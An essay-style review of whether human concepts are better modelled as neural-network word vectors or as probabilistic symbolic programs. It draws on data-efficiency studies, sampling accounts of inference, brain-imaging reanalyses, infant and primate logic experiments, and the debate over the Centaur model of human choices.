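In practice, people have limited time and memory, so learning can let them consider concepts they previously couldn't. Suppose a learner can handle only five symbols at once. "Red or square, but not both" needs nine, so the learner can't consider it. But the learner can store "red and not square" as a single unit, A, and "square and not red" as another, B. Each takes four symbols, and "A or B" takes three, so the learner can now consider the whole concept.

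They also reject the premise that concepts like CARBURETOR have no internal structure. A text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. In the same way, a concept may consist of simpler computations that aren't concepts, which would explain why people can't define it in words.

Finally, they suggest that having a concept is a matter of degree. If T(c) is the amount of information in the concept c, and R(c) is the amount the learner still has to take from outside to pick it out, then

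$$\text{degree of possession of }c=T(c)-R(c)$$

They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains roughly 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary word processor, the typist must supply nearly all of that information. With one that has an unlabeled button for each of the book's 4,850 or so sentences, the typist supplies only their order, about 52,400 bits, so the word processor already contains 91% of the information. One with a single button for the whole book contains practically all of it. Although all three can produce the book, it would be strange to say that they contain it equally.

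On this measure, the "wudsy" learner did acquire something. Specifying a hypothesis with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. The three examples raised the probability of "blue and circle" from 0.1 to 0.70, which reduced the bits needed to specify it from 3.3 to 0.5.

Fodor's defenders can object that those bits measure how sure the learner is of what "wudsy" means. Someone who is certain that "wudsy" means "circle" can still think about blue circles. Rule and Piantadosi reply that a change in belief also changes how easily a concept comes to mind, so the two kinds of learning are not as separate as Fodor thought. Their reply seems right for a vast space of possible concepts, most of which a person will never consider, but less convincing for a list of four. The argument from limited memory is stronger because it doesn't depend on redefining what it means to have a concept. Fodor's test for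 learning was whether a mind can afterwards think something it couldn't before, and the learner who stores A and B passes it. Fodor granted that memory limits restrict what people can think, but regarded such limits as irrelevant to the theory.

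## Whether minds and brains could work this way

A model can give humanlike answers in a way that no human could. It might need more text than anyone hears in a lifetime, or more computation than a brain can do in the second a person takes to answer. It might also lack something people have, such as eyes. Most comparisons so far test only whether the answers match, without accounting for these differences.

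### Millions of words and trillions of words

A child in a talkative home hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five, according to Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. Children who hear much less talk may hear only 6 million by then, and they too can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, estimate that human learners need 10 million to 100 million words. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, put Llama 3's training data at up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At a million words a month, a child would need about a million years to hear that much.

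This objection does not apply to the oldest vector model. Landauer and Dumais's program was trained on 4.6 million words, as many as a talkative family uses in five months. It matched foreign applicants on the synonym test, but it learned only which words are alike.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, tests what a language model can learn from a human amount of text by limiting entrants to 100 million words. In 2023 the best entries did as well as the much larger Llama 2 at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and came within a few percentage points of people. The winning team ran its model through the same text more than 450 times, which no child could do. When Wilcox and colleagues repeated the training with only 20 passes, the scores fell slightly.

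Knowledge of the world has proved harder to learn. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries still matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar after the organizers capped the number of passes at ten. But the entries fell short of people on language understanding and scored close to chance on a test of everyday knowledge. The organizers also found that 100 million words are too few for a model to learn new tasks reliably from examples in its input. GPT-4 and Gemma learned "wudsy" from such examples, so their success is weak evidence of what a learner with a child's experience could do.

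*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) came closer to a child's experience by using transcripts of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking homes. Models trained on all 2.8 million tokens chose the grammatical sentence up to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their similarities between words correlated with people's at no more than 0.17. One test gives a made-up name to a member of a familiar category and checks whether the model expects it to have the category's properties. The models scored between 50% and 51% on this test and no better on everyday knowledge.

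This test is harsh, since 2.8 million tokens is less than three months of speech in a talkative home. The same models improved on all four tests when trained on more text, but the extra text was up to 200 million words of simple dialogue that GPT-4 wrote. Feng and colleagues suspect that talk at home contains too little about the wider world, and that books and outings supply the rest.

Children also see and touch what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, together with what people said to the child. Given a common word such as "ball", the network picked the right picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The vocabulary test was modest, but the result shows that ordinary learning methods can use a small part of one child's experience to connect some words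 with things. Adding pictures has helped less in the BabyLM Challenge. In its first year, entries that could use other kinds of data generally did worse than entries limited to 10 million words of text.

Frank suggests two other reasons why children need less data. Adults talk with them and adjust to what they understand, and children may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events. Defenders of probabilistic programs rely on the second reason. Their models learn from very few examples partly because researchers have built in a lot of knowledge. The tug-of-war program starts with numbers, addition, and people who persist from one match to the next. The model of colliding balls starts with roughly Newtonian physics. The "wudsy" learner starts with BLUE, CIRCLE, "and" and "or", and researchers give it objects already separated from the background and described.

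There is good evidence that babies track objects and look for causes early, so it is reasonable to assume that some knowledge is innate, though not all of it has to be. In 2011 Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum showed that an ideal learner could work out general principles of causation from evidence about several small systems, almost as quickly as if it had known them from the start. But their learner began with a logical language for expressing those principles. Nobody has shown that a probabilistic program could start from the sights and sounds a child gets and arrive at a child's concepts.

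Neural networks can acquire similar biases through practice, as Lake and Baroni's network did with its invented languages, but that network practiced symbolic rules far more than any child does. Griffiths and colleagues concede that networks trained on only as much input as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

### The cost of running the program

Probabilistic programs need little data but can need an enormous amount of computing. Suppose 20 players each play 10 matches and may be lazy in any of them. These 200 yes-or-no variables have about 10^60 possible combinations, and an exact answer may depend on all of them. Some methods can avoid most of this work when the variables affect one another in simple ways. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard even for Bayesian networks. Any method that was fast in every case would also quickly solve a huge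 class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The usual reply is that people approximate by imagining a few possibilities and answering from those. Edward Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated in 2014 how little accuracy this can lose. Suppose someone has to choose between two options, and the probability that the better one is right is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. Perfect calculation gives the right answer 75% of the time. Someone who imagines a single case, drawn from the correct posterior, and answers from it is right 66.7% of the time.

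| Cases imagined | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 66.7% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 75% |

Imagining extra cases takes time that the person could spend on the next decision. If only right answers bring a reward, imagining one case per decision brings the most reward per minute unless acting on a decision takes at least 39 times as long as imagining a case.

Vul and Harold Pashler had already found signs of such sampling in 2008. They asked 428 people eight questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second guess. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, although a second guess should add nothing if people report the best estimate their knowledge supports. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another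 person's guess would have, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. These results would be expected if each guess is a fresh sample and samples taken close together resemble each other. But people may instead have remembered their first answer and stayed near it, which would explain the effect of the delay without sampling.

Sampling can also explain why people misjudge Linda, but getting samples from the right distribution may be the hard part. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij pointed out that approximating a Bayesian answer is also intractable in general. A model therefore has to specify which inferences people can approximate well and explain why those are easier, but few do.

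Response times give more direct evidence of how people make judgments. In 2015, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues found that people took longer to predict whether a ball would go through a hole when the outcome was harder to call. This fits the idea that people keep running mental simulations until the results are clear enough, but many theories of decision-making also predict slow answers to close questions. Eye movements give more specific evidence. In 2017, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate. People often looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision, but seldom did so when asked to judge only what happened.

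Other timing data count against the simplest version, plain rejection sampling, which slows down in proportion to how improbable the evidence is. It needs about seven runs for each one it keeps when the evidence has a probability of 14%, but 10,000 when the probability is one in 10,000. People also read improbable words more slowly, but in the standard theory the delay grows only with the logarithm of the improbability. In 2023 Jacob Hoover, Piantadosi and colleagues found that it grows somewhat faster than that and varies more for surprising words, as expected if readers guess and check. It still grows far too slowly for plain rejection sampling, so if readers do sample, they must make better guesses.

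Vectors have an advantage here because a language model does the same amount of computing for a surprising word as for a predictable one. People may get a similar benefit by reusing earlier work, as Samuel Gershman and Goodman proposed in 2014. Someone who has judged hundreds of matches may be able to estimate well from the results without simulating anything. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with a machine when they trained Llama on the answers of probabilistic programs. Reuse works best for familiar kinds of question, but the programs were supposed to explain how people cope with unfamiliar ones.

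### Knives, umbrellas and goals

In text-trained vectors, "knife" is near "blade" and "sharp", but these are just more words. Lake and Murphy argue that such vectors therefore can't explain how someone sees a crusted knife on the dinner table and calls it dirty. They require only that a theory's representations could describe the world if connected to perception and action, not that the theory include these itself.

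Attaching them was not enough in the systems they tried. They showed an object-recognition network that could identify ordinary umbrellas photographs of frogs and other animals sheltering under leaves and flowers. The network typically ranked "umbrella" 181st out of 1,000 possible labels for these photographs. People see the resemblance at once because they know what umbrellas are for, which a picture doesn't show directly.

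Lake and Murphy's objection about goals is more general. A model that only predicts text has no desires that lead it to say something. People, by contrast, rarely just label things. They say "I was hoping for a butter knife" because they want something that isn't there.

People also change their beliefs because of what they hear, and this requires stable beliefs. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, preferred "mammals" to "fish" as a completion of "Dolphins are", but preferred "fish" to "mammal" for "A dolphin is a". Across 31 animals, its singular and plural answers disagreed more often than they agreed. Current models, which also learn from images, easily handle the leaf umbrella and dolphin examples. The objections about goals and about learning from text alone don't depend on these failures.

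Piantadosi and Hill use conceptual role to answer a stronger claim, that a system can't learn any meanings from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated that claim in 2020 with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's conversations and learns to use the word "coconut" correctly but couldn't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that many words have meanings that don't depend on picking anything out. A treaty is still valid after the paper burns, and people would recognize a postage stamp made of clear glass because they know what stamps do. On their view, reference is one optional part of a word's role. People had a concept of water even when they didn't know it was H2O and couldn't identify it by its chemistry.

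Piantadosi and Hill argue that text could reveal a lot about people's concepts because those concepts produced it, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the most humanlike understanding may need experience of acting in a world like ours.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "meaning", but for a theory of human concepts it is more useful to ask which parts of a concept text can supply. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words from people and from four language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini). The questions included how pleasant or exciting a word is, and how much people experience it through each of six senses and by moving various parts of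 the body. For each model and question, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

| Kind of question | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness and similar | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

The evidence about what images contribute is weak. All six successes in the last two rows came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text, and GPT-4 improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on questions related to vision. But Gemini had also learned from images and had no successes in those rows, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may score higher. The order of the three rows is more informative. People often write about whether a flower is pleasant, but seldom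 about how the torso moves when someone picks one.

A symbol in a probabilistic program has even less contact with the world. Nothing in the table-tennis program connects `strength` with muscles. Renaming the function from `strength` to `f17` wouldn't change any answer, and the program would work just as well for a spelling contest among children who don't always concentrate. Lake and Murphy point out that psychologists have long argued about how mental symbols connect to perception, so the problem isn't unique to word vectors.

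Defenders of programs can borrow Piantadosi and Hill's reply that a symbol gets its meaning from its role in the program. On that view, strength at table tennis and skill at spelling are the same concept unless a larger program tells them apart. Defenders can also write programs whose outputs are things people see or do. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's program for a handwritten character produces pen strokes and an image, so people can use the same concept to read and write. The physics programs produce positions that a learner can check against a picture. Scientists have built such links for characters and blocks, but not for most of the concepts people have. Linking vectors to perception is easier, since networks that process images and sounds already produce vectors.

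### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists can test vectors against the brain itself. They record activity while people read words or listen to stories, then look for weights that turn a word's vector into the activity at each place in the brain:

$$\hat y_v=\sum_i \beta_{vi}\,x_i$$

Here x_i is an entry of the word's vector, and the weight β_vi is how much that entry contributes at place v. In 2008 Tom Mitchell and colleagues tested this model with 60 nouns and nine people. Each noun's vector recorded how often it occurred in text with 25 verbs such as "eat" and "push". They fitted the weights on 58 nouns, predicted the brain images for the other two, and used the predictions to tell which image belonged to which noun. They were right 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Text therefore contains information that also shapes the brain's response to a word.

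The vectors of language models seemed to do far better. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models and found that, for some recordings of people reading sentences, the best models predicted nearly all of the brain activity that could be predicted given the noise. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. Some researchers concluded that the brain, like these models, is a machine for predicting words.

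Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the same recordings in 2024, and much of the success disappeared. Brain scans change slowly, so sentences read one after another produce similar images. The earlier analysis had split such neighbors between the fitting and testing data, and a predictor based only on which sentences were neighbors beat the language models. With a stricter split, an untrained language model predicted no more than the length and position of the sentence did. Trained models predicted more, but for the main set of recordings, static word vectors accounted for most of the gain and context added a little. The case for vectors of word meaning therefore remains fairly strong, but the case that brains process sentences as language models do is much weaker.

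Even if word vectors predicted brain activity very well, that would not show whether the brain represents concepts as vectors or as programs. The weights can differ at every place in the brain, so success shows only that the vector contains the information the activity depends on. Word vectors might also predict the activity of a brain that ran symbolic programs on networks of neurons. The recordings also come mainly from areas that process language. Evelina Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that these areas contribute little to thinking, because some patients who have lost nearly all language can still do arithmetic and reason about causes.

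Other scans offer evidence about how the brain represents structure. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene had people read sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". In the left temporal lobe they found one small region whose activity depended on what did the hitting and a neighboring one whose activity depended on what got hit. The brain seems to keep track of roles separately from the things that fill them. Symbolic programs and tensor products both do this, so the result is compatible with either.

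### Objects, cups and infants

In 2023 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum collected evidence of this kind from outside the study of language. They identify a language of thought by six features that tend to occur together. Its representations have separate parts, keep roles independent of what fills them, apply predicates to things, include logical operators such as "not" and "or", stand for abstract categories, and can be used in inference whatever their subject.

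They find several of these features in vision. When people watch moving objects, they seem to open a temporary record of each object's properties and keep it as the object moves. People can forget an object's color but remember which way it was tilted, which suggests that the record has separate parts. The contents also seem abstract. If a picture of a dog has appeared on an object, people respond faster to a bark from that object than to one from another, so the record can't be just a stored picture. A vector could account for the forgetting, because one entry can become noisy while another stays accurate, but it needs something like binding to keep the dog attached to its object.

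Some evidence that minds use logic comes from infants. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed babies of 12 and 19 months two objects whose tops looked the same. A cup scooped up one of them so that only its top showed and the babies couldn't tell which it was. Then the other object came into view. The babies looked longer when the cup turned out to hold a duplicate of the object outside it. They seem to have reasoned that the cup held one object or the other, that it didn't hold the one they could see, and therefore that it held the other.

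Monkeys have passed a harder test. An experimenter hides one treat in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a treat, while each cup in the untouched pair has only an even chance of holding one. In 2021 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that monkeys prefer the certain cup.

An animal could make this choice without the symbols OR and NOT. Anything that revises its expectations correctly will assign the remaining cups probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and pick the cup with probability 1. A probabilistic program can do this, but so can a network that has learned to track where food is. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that babies and monkeys draw such conclusions than they do about the format they use.

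Sam McGrath, Ellie Pavlick and colleagues turned this worry into a general objection in their commentary. They asked whether a language of thought consists of the six features or whether the features are only signs that one is present, like a bear's footprints. If it consists of them, a neural network that has all six has a language of thought, and the evidence doesn't count against networks. If they are only signs, someone still has to explain what the underlying mechanism is and why it makes them occur together. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argued that the networks of the time lacked the features, but that answer depends on what networks can do, which has been changing quickly.

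### Squares and baboons

Stanislas Dehaene's group in Paris looked for symbols in the perception of shapes, which is much simpler than logic. Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues (2021) showed people six four-sided shapes, five of them the same apart from size and rotation. In the sixth, one corner was out of place, always by the same amount. People found the odd one much more easily when the shapes were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. French adults and kindergartners showed this pattern, as did Himba adults in Namibia with no schooling. Baboons learned the task and could find the odd one out among other kinds of pictures, but even after long training they did no better with regular shapes than with irregular ones.

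A neural network for recognizing objects reproduced the baboons' errors but not the people's, which fitted a model that lists exact properties such as right angles, parallel sides and equal lengths. In 2022 the group, working with Ellis and Tenenbaum, extended this work to program induction. They wrote a small drawing language with commands for tracing lines and curves and for repeating or combining pieces. The longer a shape's shortest program in this language, the harder people found the shape to remember. These results are some of the best evidence for mental programs because they don't depend on words and hold for people without schooling.

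The contrast with neural networks has since weakened. In 2024 Declan Campbell, Griffiths and colleagues gave similar tasks to much larger networks trained on huge image collections, and these networks showed a more humanlike preference for regular shapes. They had seen far more pictures than a kindergartner has, many of them full of human-made rectangles and perhaps geometry diagrams. The result shows that a network can acquire the preference without built-in symbols, but not that French five-year-olds and Himba adults acquire it the same way.

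The baboon results are also awkward for Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' view that many animals have a language of thought. Dehaene's group thinks that only humans have mental languages of the kind that describes shapes. Both groups could be right if monkeys have some structured representations, such as of which cup holds the food, but can't combine them into longer programs. Nobody has yet tested the same baboons with both the cups and the squares.

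## Whether the accounts compete at all

The evidence from brains and babies may fail to separate vectors from programs because both descriptions are true. Similarly, a computer can be described as switching currents on and off or as running a spreadsheet, and the two descriptions don't compete. The main proposals allow for this, because Piantadosi and colleagues make a claim about the process of thinking and Goodman and colleagues don't.

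In practice, defenders of programs also make claims about mental processes, and on those claims the two accounts do compete. For example, these defenders explain errors on the Linda problem by how many cases people imagine, and they infer people's basic logical operations from how easily people learn rules.

### Symbols running on a network

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that a network that thinks systematically is just running a system of symbols, and that psychology is about the symbols. Connectionists had objected that neurons are slow and work in parallel, and that human behavior varies in ways that strict rules don't. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that these facts concern the hardware. They point to the VAX, a common computer of the time, which sends pulses through a large part of its memory at once whenever it reads from it, yet runs programs that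 mostly take one step at a time. Strict rules on noisy hardware would also produce variable behavior.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* describes a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks only associate unstructured representations, they can't explain much of thought. If the networks process structured representations, they describe how the brain implements thinking and add nothing to psychology.

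*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) criticizes both parts of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, which starts from networks in which one unit stands for one concept and then assumes that spreading a concept over many units changes nothing. If that assumption were right, no network could combine concepts, not even one built to run a symbolic program. Everyone agrees that such networks are possible, so the assumption must be wrong.

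Chalmers trained one network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers each, and a second to turn the numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive. After training on 75 of the 125 possible pairs, the second network got the other 50 right. A symbolic program would extract "John" and "Michael" and then put them in their new places, but this network handles the sentence's structure without extracting them.

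Smolensky's matrices show how that can work. In the earlier example, the role of chaser was (1, 1) and the role of chased was (1, −1). Changing the signs in the second column of a matrix therefore swaps the two roles:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats chase dogs}}\;\rightarrow\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs chase cats}}$$

The operation is the same for any two animals, and nothing in it looks up which animals they are.

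Chalmers's sentences were very simple, and the network saw 60% of them in training, which Chalmers admits is not a model of how people learn. A follower of Fodor can also say that the method works only because the matrix is a sum of parts in roles, which makes it a language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes implementing some language of thought from implementing a particular version that theorists already had in mind. In the first sense, the tensor products that McCoy and colleagues found in trained networks could count as a new language of thought. Fodor would keep the hypothesis, but how the network works would be a discovery about thinking rather than a detail of the hardware.

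Chalmers adds a parody in which two behaviorists, Fido and Pavlovian, tell the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or merely implement behaviorism. But conditioning is only one of the things minds do, and so is combining concepts. A network might implement symbols when it understands "dogs chase cats" but not when it judges a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin.

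### Symbols for the problem, networks for the process

Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbolic systems describe the problem that minds solve, and something like a neural network describes how they solve it. They borrow Marr's example of bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how.

"Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?" argues that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn from little data used to count as evidence that human mental processes are symbolic, because symbolic models had these abilities and neural networks didn't. Now networks show them too. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. The abilities therefore no longer indicate which kind of process people use. But the networks learned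 from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic systems or products of them, so explaining what such a network is doing requires mentioning the system it approximates.

Approximate logic may even describe human reasoning better than exact logic does. World knowledge interferes with both people's and language models' judgments of whether an argument is logically valid. A network that has learned to be nearly logical makes such mistakes naturally, while a logical system needs an extra assumption to produce them.

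The argument takes away support for symbols as the human process, but it gives little support to networks, since it shows only that a network can have the same abilities. Griffiths and colleagues mostly accept this, and say that anyone defending symbols as the process now needs new evidence or must show that the networks succeed by implementing symbols. A harder question is where the training data came from. People invented language and mathematics, and the first to do so had no earlier symbolic system to practice on.

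Griffiths and colleagues propose four lines of research:

- Researchers should design tasks that differ from anything in a language model's training data and are equally fair to people and machines. They should compare errors, response times and what learners can put into words as well as accuracy. Loo and colleagues' study of "wudsy" did part of this.
- They should look inside networks to find out whether these implement symbols, do something so different that psychology should drop symbols, or do something in between.
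- They should train networks on what a child experiences, without the vast diet of code and text.
- They should build models that predict human behavior in detail and whose inner workings count as hypotheses about people's.

### Synthesis and pluralism

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, thinks that language models already combine the two approaches. Language has regular patterns, such as verbs taking "-ed" when prepositions never do, and messier ones, such as "a group of students" taking either "is" or "are". A network can learn both because of functions like σ, which word2vec uses to turn a score into a probability. The output of σ changes gradually around zero, with σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and σ(0.5) = 0.62, but is almost all-or-nothing further out, with σ(−6) = 0.002 and σ(6) = 0.998.

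Her evidence comes from studies of small parts of networks. In one translation system, changing a single unit changed the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" from *las partes interesadas* to *los partidos interesados*. Both are correct Spanish, but the second means political parties, and the article, noun and adjective changed gender together. In GPT-2, researchers traced how the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It also uses some of the same components in a task about the colors of objects.

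The mechanism looks like a rule, but Griffiths and colleagues note that it breaks when the sentence's syntax changes slightly. A reviewer of Boleda's paper objected that nobody has shown such mechanisms scale up to the general rules and logical inferences that symbolic systems handle. Boleda agrees that much more research is needed and that her definition of "near-symbolic" is loose. Most of the evidence also concerns grammar, whereas she regards word meaning as the messiest part of language, so her thesis is better supported for sentences than for concepts. She also grants that the brain is the final test of any theory of cognition.

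Pluralists doubt that there is a single thing for the accounts to disagree about. Machery would drop the word "concept", since prototypes, stored examples and theories are so different. Word vectors might then be the right account of prototypes, and probabilistic programs the right account of theories.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea keeps the word "concept" but treats it as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. If a concept is anything a mind can freely recombine, then young children, computers and perhaps some animals have concepts. A stricter definition could also require working memory, control of attention and the ability to draw on specialized systems, such as those for space and movement. Shea thinks that human thinking combines free recombination with these specialized systems. Someone who hears of an aphid-sized accordion might combine the two concepts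 for the first time, then use a sense of size to see that no finger would fit the keys.

This picture is plausible, but a pluralist can explain almost any result by saying that people used the other format this time. The view is testable only if it predicts when people switch. The induction experiments suggest what such a prediction would look like, since the same people used the food web to reason about a disease and the family tree to reason about a gene. Neither Machery's position nor Shea's includes a general rule for when people switch.

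### When both formats can do everything

Neither format can do work that the other can't, so dividing the work that way can't settle whether the accounts compete. Probabilistic programs can represent any distribution that a computer can calculate. Networks of very simple units can implement any computing machine, as Fodor and Pylyshyn and their opponents agreed. Each account can therefore copy any successful model that the other produces.

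A theory is informative only if it adds restrictions. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, recall Pylyshyn's 1979 remark that a model with no restrictions is a Turing machine, and one with all possible restrictions is a whole human being. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly argue that a theory of the mind must rule out some data. No serious theory allows memories to become more available as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones.

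Suppose two systems store the birthplaces of 50 presidents. One keeps a list and reads it from the top until it reaches the right name, which takes about 25 steps on average. The other adds all the facts into one vector of 10,000 entries, as in the earlier example, and answers with one division and one search of its vocabulary. Both can answer every question, but adding more facts affects them differently.

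| | List | Single vector |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to find a fact among 50 | 25.5 | same as for 100 |
| Average steps to find a fact among 100 | 50.5 | same as for 50 |
| Cosine with the right answer, 50 facts | exact match | 0.14 |
| Cosine with the right answer, 100 facts | exact match | 0.10 |

The list gets slower and the vector gets less reliable. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this kind of evidence. They say that a system's absolute speed depends on its hardware, but its relative speed on different inputs helps to identify the process.

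People's errors can also help distinguish the accounts. The simplest way of looking up roles in Smolensky's matrices is less accurate for similar concepts, so a person who stores thoughts this way should mix up who chased whom more often with cats and dogs than with cats and trucks. A program doesn't predict this, because its symbols have no such similarity. A third test is how hard people find different rules to learn.

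Either side can change its model after seeing experimental results. A defender of programs can add an index to a list of facts so that every fact is equally quick to find, and a defender of vectors can add a projection that separates cats from dogs. The format predicts very little until the theorist also specifies the basic operations and how much time or effort each one takes.

### Predicting without a mechanism

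A model might also predict people's behavior very well without implying anything about how they think. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built such a model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B further to predict the choices. The training added only 0.15% as many parameters as Llama already had.

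Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not seen. Its score was equivalent to giving each choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models and 56% for Llama alone. It beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did better on a version of a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and on a choice among three options when its training had included no three-option tasks of that kind.

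Some of this success comes from regularities that have little to do with the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur fit people best and deleted everything except the person's earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of them. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, Centaur beat the specialized models on all four, although a model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices poorly. Centaur did better with the original text, so it uses the task descriptions to some extent. People's past choices are legitimate evidence about their next one, but we can learn little about how people understand a task from a model that relies on those choices this heavily.

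Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why predicting the next choice can be easy. In one task, option 1 gives a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gives one 20% of the time, and after 50 trials the odds swap. If someone notices and switches once, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. When that model plays by itself, it never switches. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner in this task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

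Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in a task that rewards exploring when many choices remain, and found that its average earnings and its exploration resembled people's. In the same task, Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better option as fewer choices remained, and found a pattern unlike people's. Both results can be true, since a model can match an average without matching the pattern that the experiment was designed to reveal.

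Other critics point to abilities Centaur has that people lack. According to Science (2025), it can recall far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. Binz and colleagues found that people respond more slowly when Centaur is less certain of their choice. But the researchers used a known psychological law to predict response times from Centaur's uncertainty, so the finding isn't evidence that Centaur takes the same steps as people.

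Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a humanlike process from humanlike answers, which is like explaining how an airplane flies by how birds flap their wings. They found that other language models, given only a description of one task, fit people about as well as Centaur in some cases. Their test covered 300 decisions, too few to reliably detect a small difference, but their argument about the fallacy doesn't depend on the result.

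*Centaur: A model without a theory* also objects that successful prediction isn't explanation. Prediction can still be useful without explanation. Namazova and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold and has become a standard tool in chemistry. Psychologists can use a good predictor to see how much of people's behavior a theory has yet to explain.

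Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on a task in which people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of different reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the data and suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. This rule fit the choices better than the three in the original study, scoring 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, but Centaur scored 72.5. In the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong, people had sided with a better expert against a majority of weaker ones. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting and trusting the best expert, and the score fell to 71.7.

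The new model is a short formula that anyone can check by hand. It isn't evidence for either account of concepts over the other, because a program or a pair of weight vectors could compute it. A researcher who uses Centaur this way also has to check that each pattern it picks up comes from how people weigh the experts, not from the order of the answers in the data.
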